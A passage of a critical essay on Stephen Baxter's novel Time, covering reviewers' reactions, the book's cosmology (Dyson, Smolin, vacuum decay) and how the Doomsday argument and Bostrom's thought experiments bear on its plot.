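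Several reviewers wanted more of the squid. Langford thinks they upstage the human characters. Christian Sauvé says they offered enough material for another book, and complains that Baxter drops them as the novel advances. A reader on BookWyrm had hoped they would become the dominant species.

Baxter also published the squid plot as a short story, "Sheena 5", with a different ending. On its own, the plot doesn't have to fit Taine's prediction or the fate of the universe. The story appeared in *Analog* in May 2000 and, according to Author Wars' *Sheena 5*, won the magazine's award for best short story and was nominated for a Hugo.

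### Panic and the Blue children

Taine's prediction makes people aware that their species is mortal, which is roughly what the Eden League accuses Bootstrap of doing to squid. Many people take it badly. John Walker's review at Fourmilab mentions apathy, hedonism, denial, suicide cults, religious revivals and wars to settle old scores while there is still time. Logos con carne adds that some people start killing others, mostly offstage, and that one man blows up MIT. Evidence that humanity has distant descendants calms everyone until rumours and conspiracy theories start to spread.

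Malenfant has already given a good reason not to panic. At the meeting in Manhattan, Taine asks whether it matters when extinction comes, since it must come eventually. Malenfant replies that he knows he will die someday, but that doesn't mean he wants Taine to blow his brains out now. Taine agrees and says the game is worth playing for its own sake. By that reasoning, a catastrophe at least 150 years away is no reason for anyone alive in 2010 to join a suicide cult. Emma watches children playing in Central Park and wonders whether there will be a last day when the last children play there.

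Sauvé calls the public reaction "far too extreme and simplistic". He thinks people have an unlimited capacity for denial. He also thinks they have been immune to talk of the end of the world since the Y2K scare, when many expected computers to fail at the start of 2000. And he is tired of hard science fiction in which cults spring up in response to any change. Walker thinks the novel is magnificent. He finds its characters eccentric but believable, and says it is as hard to put down as any thriller he has read in years.

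Walker doesn't defend the panic, though, and his list includes denial, which is what Sauvé would expect. The history of the real argument favours Sauvé. Leslie and Gott had already published it, and there were no riots. In Baxter's defence, the people in his novel also have a mission following up a signal from the future, which is harder to dismiss than an argument about birth rank. Sauvé doesn't believe in the catastrophe, but he admits that it gives the plot a "delicious urgency".

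Frightened people also turn on children. The children Emma sees in the park are playing a complicated game of shifting patterns that looks almost mathematical, and she reflects that children are said to be getting brighter. Soon super-intelligent children appear all over the world, apparently at random, and solve problems that researchers have failed to solve for centuries. All of them are obsessed with the image of a blue circle, which Langford identifies as the gateway on Cruithne. Like Sheena, they were given extraordinary minds to serve someone else's purposes, in their case those of the Downstreamers, the novel's name for humanity's descendants in the very distant future.

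Some people celebrate these children, but others call them "Blues" and persecute them. According to Sauvé, people beat up and abandon the children, and governments eventually attack them with nuclear weapons. He takes this as another sign of Baxter's low opinion of humanity, and jokes that Baxter must have been bullied at school for being clever. Langford would like to believe such persecution couldn't happen, but thinks history makes it all too plausible. Langford is more convincing here, because although mass panic over a date two centuries away is hard to imagine, people have often attacked a visible minority they did not understand.

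## Does the story bear the argument out?

If Taine is right, the Downstreamers who send the message and influence the Blue children will almost certainly never exist. They appear in the novel because Baxter tells the history of humanity twice.

### Two histories

In the first history, humanity does everything Malenfant hopes for. Michael, one of the Blue children, describes this history to him in Baxter's opening pages. Humans spread through the universe and find life everywhere, but no minds except those they bring with them or create. When the stars go out, they live on the energy of gravity. They learn that their universe evolved from earlier, simpler ones, which had no minds either. An age of war follows, then an age of suicide, and only a few refuse to die.

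The gateway on Cruithne lets Malenfant's contemporaries see this future. Sheena and a robot go through it in longer and longer jumps, and Langford's Ansible review describes a view of people harnessing stars, then whole galaxies, then black holes. Malenfant, Emma and Taine make a different journey through hundreds of universes, which Publishers Weekly calls a "Cook's tour". By the end of the first history, according to Logos con carne, humanity has moved into a "lossless computing substrate", where minds can keep thinking but will eventually have thought everything. TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, gives the age of these minds as more than 10^117 years.

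Some Downstreamers decide that history should have gone differently, and they use up the universe's last resources to change it. This begins the second history, in which Malenfant hears the message. A group of Blue children receives a lump of ultra-dense quark matter from the future, survives the US military's attempts to stop them, and jumps ahead to roughly the date Taine predicted. There they set off vacuum decay. According to Anthony Campbell's 2003 review, Malenfant realises as he dies that this will produce countless new universes where intelligent life can flourish. The new vacuum forms black holes much more readily, according to TV Tropes, and each black hole produces a universe.

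### Thinking for ever

The first history builds on the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 paper *Time Without End*, which asked whether life could last for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Dyson assumed that a creature's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature, T, while the power it needs is proportional to T². A colder creature thinks more slowly but gets more thoughts out of each joule. If its temperature falls with time as t^(−2/3), then:

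total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−2/3) dt, which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−4/3) dt, which stays finite

Cold creatures also find it hard to get rid of waste heat, so Dyson proposed that they hibernate for longer and longer periods. He calculated that a society as complex as ours could live forever this way on the energy the Sun gives out in eight hours.

Dyson assumed that the universe's expansion was slowing down. In 1998, a year before the novel appeared, astronomers found that it is speeding up. If the dark energy responsible stays constant, space will never get colder than about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, and only a limited supply of energy will remain within reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded in 2000 that life could not continue for ever under those conditions. Recent measurements give some evidence that dark energy may be weakening, which would reopen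 the question.

The Downstreamers' black holes are a real source of energy, but a slow one. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes radiate and gradually evaporate. One with the mass of 100 billion Suns would take about 10^100 years to evaporate, emitting an average of around 10^−50 watts. TV Tropes credits the Downstreamers with the power of several galaxies, which they could not get from this radiation. A spinning black hole would be more useful, since slowing it down could in principle release up to 29 per cent of its energy.

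Lossless computing also has some basis in physics. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must give off heat when it erases information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it could in principle compute without erasing any. But a machine with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. If it runs for ever without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, which is the Downstreamers' predicament. A real machine would also have to erase information to correct its errors. The blogger at Logos con carne suspects that Baxter worked backwards from what the plot needed.

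### Breeding universes

The plan to create new universes comes from the physicist Lee Smolin, whose *The Life of the Cosmos* appeared in 1997. Smolin proposed that matter falling into a black hole rebounds to form a new universe, with physical constants slightly different from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes have many offspring, so after enough generations most universes should make many black holes. Michael's account of earlier, simpler universes follows this idea closely.

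Nobody has observed a black hole producing a universe, but Smolin made a prediction that astronomers could test. He argued that no neutron star should be much heavier than 1.6 times the mass of the Sun, because more black holes form when the maximum mass of neutron stars is lower. Since 2010 astronomers have found several neutron stars of about twice the Sun's mass, which counts against at least that version of the theory.

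Even if Smolin is right, a universe with many black holes is not guaranteed to have many minds. The universe of the first history has plenty of black holes, but intelligence evolved there only once. The Downstreamers are relying on sheer numbers, and they may never find out whether the plan worked. Backreaction's *can we make new universe* (2021) explains that a universe made in a related way, from a "false vacuum", would lose its connection to its parent within a fraction of a second and look like a small black hole from outside.

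A false vacuum is a state of empty space that seems stable but is not the one with the lowest energy. Vacuum decay begins when a bubble of lower-energy vacuum forms inside it. If the bubble's radius is R, its wall costs energy σ per unit of area, and the new vacuum saves energy ε per unit of volume, then, leaving gravity aside, its total energy is:

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A small bubble shrinks because growing would add more energy to its wall than its interior would release. Once its radius R exceeds 2σ/ε, growing releases energy overall, and the wall soon approaches the speed of light.

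The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our own vacuum is false, provided the present theory of particles holds at very high energies. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in 2017 that it should nevertheless last more than 10^58 years, with 95 per cent confidence. There is no established way for a lump of quark matter to hasten its decay. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed in 1980 that space inside a bubble of new vacuum would probably collapse almost at once, and they remarked that this removed even the comforting possibility of some new form of life there. The Blue children would therefore have to engineer a vacuum that avoided this collapse.

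They couldn't destroy the whole universe either. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, a wave that left the Solar System today would never reach galaxies now more than about 16 billion light years away, because the space in between would grow too quickly.

Langford admires the last glimpse of the squid, leaving the Solar System at close to the speed of light with the wave behind them. In principle they could outrun it, although he writes that they can never quite do so. A ship with a head start of one light year and a steady acceleration equal to Earth's gravity would stay ahead of light for as long as its engines ran. But if the fuel ran out at 99 per cent of the speed of light, with the wave one light year behind, the wave would catch the squid after a century of Solar System time, or 14 years on board.

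### Was Taine right?

Anyone who made Taine's prediction in the first history was badly wrong. If a trillion trillion people lived in that history, a modest number for a species that fills the universe, then everyone born by 2010 was in the first ten-trillionth. In *Deep Time*, a lecture given at Westminster Abbey, the philosopher Stephen Clark (2001) uses the novel's opening to show what the Doomsday argument excludes. He imagines blindfolded people in rooms that hold five, fifty, five hundred and so on. Since the last room holds about nine-tenths of them, each should guess that they are in it. By the same reasoning, Clark says, no one will ever get to say Michael's line about humans spreading in waves across the universe. That is too strong, because the argument makes such a future only improbable. The people of the first history are misled by the argument, like Bostrom's Cro-Magnon man.

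In the second history, Taine's prediction comes true. If births continue at 130 million a year until the end, about 143 billion people will have lived, and the people of 2010 will come roughly four-fifths of the way through all births. Normally this would be some evidence for the argument. In Bostrom's standard example, an early end is about 20 times more likely under a forecast that takes birth rank into account than under one that doesn't.

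But Taine's forecast helps to bring about the ending. Malenfant builds the receiver and goes to Cruithne because he believes it, and the people who intervene from the future exist only because an earlier version of the forecast failed. Taine's success is like that of a fortune-teller who predicts a fire, when an arsonist hears the prediction and starts one on the right day. The prediction was correct, but that is no reason to consult the fortune-teller again.

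The view through the gateway is better evidence than birth rank. In Bostrom's example, the odds are about 50 to 1 in favour of the short history once birth rank is taken into account. If what the characters see is 10,000 times more likely in a long history than in a short one, the probability of a short history falls to about half of one per cent. If they were certain they had seen later humans, it would fall to zero. Fourmilab says that only showing that humans survived could falsify the Doomsday argument. That would falsify the argument's prediction, but someone could reject the argument without seeing the future, for example by adopting the self-indication assumption.

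Seeing a future outweighs birth rank as evidence only if that future is your own. Malenfant sees the future of the first history while living in the second. What he sees is accurate, but it doesn't protect him, because the Downstreamers can change the past.

### If both histories are real

Langford remarks that Baxter resolves some of his causal loops but not all. The Downstreamers prevent the history that produced them, but if that history never happened, nobody sent the message. To avoid this contradiction, we can suppose that both histories are real and each contains its own people of 2010.

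Knowing this would cancel the effect of birth rank, just as knowing about long-lived and short-lived alien civilisations would. Each history contains exactly one person with your rank, so your rank is no evidence of which history you are in, and Taine's argument fails.

As with aliens, merely suspecting that both histories are real isn't enough. Let N_long be the number of people in the first history and N_short the number in the second. The birth rank of someone alive in 2010 is (N_long + N_short)/(2 × N_short) times as likely if only the short history exists as it is if both do, which is about 3.5 trillion times on the figures above. People in 2010 who followed Taine's reasoning would therefore conclude that the first history almost certainly never happened. Ken Olum used a similar result to challenge anthropic reasoning in a 2004 paper. As the *Preprint archive* summarises it, most observers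 in an infinite universe should belong to civilisations that have spread across their galaxies. We don't, so Olum concludes that either our picture of the universe or anthropic reasoning must have an important flaw.

Joshua Knobe, Olum and Alexander Vilenkin (2006) considered a universe in which every possible history happens infinitely many times. They found that the Doomsday argument would then apply only to things that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. It could give us reason to believe that vacuum decay is a danger everywhere, but not that one group of children will cause it.

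Once the new universes are included, whether the story confirms Taine's prediction depends on the reference class. If he counts only humans, the second history ends early, as he predicted. If he counts all minds, including those in the new universes, the destruction of humanity leads to the largest population ever, which refutes his prediction and again makes the people of 2010 improbably early.

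### Adam's deer

The Downstreamers send physical signals and objects into the past. But in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) uses a series of thought experiments to show that the Doomsday argument seems to give people some power over events without any such physical means.

Adam and Eve are the only humans, and they know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceived, they would turn out to be the first two of billions, which is so improbable that the risk must be less than one in a billion. Adam then finds a way to avoid hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child, by a method that cannot fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The usual chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. But if the alternative is two billion people, the chance of being among the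 first two is one in a billion, so the odds in favour of the deer are:

1/10,000 : 1/1,000,000,000 = 100,000 : 1

In a third story, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards when Eve decides that the queen of spades will be on top. The couple resolve to have a child if the top card is any other, and can then be almost sure that it is the queen. This story is the closest of the three to Baxter's, because Eve seems to change the past.

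Bostrom also gives an example we might one day be able to try. In 2100 a world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, threatens human settlements. It resolves to build enough space colonies after each burst to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. If one burst would mean a thousand times as many people, the probability of that burst drops from 90 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

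Bostrom denies that this is magic. A falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it, and Adam's resolution is likewise only a sign that a deer will come. Bostrom thinks a deer would almost certainly not have come. Adam would have reasoned correctly from what he knew but still been wrong, because he was in the highly unusual position of being one of the first two humans. We know he would have been wrong only because we know that later people exist.

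That answer explains away the supernatural powers, but Adam is still almost certain of something that everything he knows about deer makes very unlikely. Leslie rejects the serpent's advice on the grounds that the world is indeterministic. Bostrom thinks the advice follows, but calls such results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests that a revised self-sampling assumption might avoid them. He recognises that the revision could also remove the basis of the Doomsday argument.

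If the unrevised assumption were sound, Malenfant wouldn't need to know anything about advanced waves. He could resolve to fill the Galaxy with people unless his receiver picked up a message, and then confidently expect one. But he would have to be certain of carrying out the threat, and he has trouble getting permission to launch a rocket. Bostrom similarly argues that anyone who accepts the assumption should think it astronomically unlikely that a government like UN++ will ever be in a position to carry out its plan.

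The Downstreamers are in Eve's position, and the serpent would tell them that their plan will fail. Suppose they think it has a 95 per cent chance of working, and that success would mean a million times as many minds as have ever existed. If all minds count, the fact that they come so early reduces the chance of success to about one in 50,000. In the novel, they go ahead anyway and are right to do so.

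The resemblance ends there, because Adam's resolution changes only what he should believe about the deer, and his descendants have no effect on the forest. The Downstreamers actually change the past, so someone who doubts arguments from birth rank could still accept everything they do. They also cause a disaster to create more minds, while UN++ promises to create more people to prevent one.

### What Baxter thinks

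Baxter believes neither of the ideas the plot depends on. He told Langford that he didn't take the Doomsday argument seriously, and he was even more dismissive of the figure of 200 years. In an interview for *Strange Horizons*, he told James Palmer that it is "absurd to imagine the universe is empty of mind save for us". He expects other minds to exist but to be very strange, perhaps with aims quite unlike ours.

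The empty universe nevertheless seems to have shaped the book more than the Doomsday argument did. In his 2001 essay *The Roots of Manifold*, Baxter traces *Time* to an outline he wrote in 1993 about humanity growing old alone in a dying universe, and to an old idea for a *Star Trek* story about a time paradox that changes destiny. He doesn't mention the Doomsday argument there. In the novel, the argument gives Malenfant a reason to look for a message, which the Downstreamers send because they are lonely.

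The other Manifold novels show that Baxter isn't committed to these assumptions. He keeps Malenfant but changes the answer to the Fermi paradox. In *Space*, aliens are common, but something regularly knocks every civilisation back to "pond life". In *Origin*, they are hiding and, according to Logos con carne's review of the trilogy, someone has deliberately placed humanity in a safe, empty universe. Baxter also considers several futures in his non-fiction book *Deep Future* (2001), which he described to Vector in 2010 as "a sweep through possible future histories".

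Baxter regards the ending of *Time* as hopeful. In the 1999 interview on his website, he said that humans in the novel sacrifice themselves to make the universe a better home for later races, "our metaphorical children". He told *Vector* it was "maybe a cold consolation" for people facing extinction to know that their descendants will become godlike. But the people of the second history have no godlike descendants, and it is hardly a sacrifice when most of them never agreed to it. Baxter later had doubts about rewriting history. Discussing *Transcendent* (2005), in which a far-future mind meddles with our present in search of redemption, he wrote that it would be "morally vacuous" for an advanced civilisation to wipe out the past.
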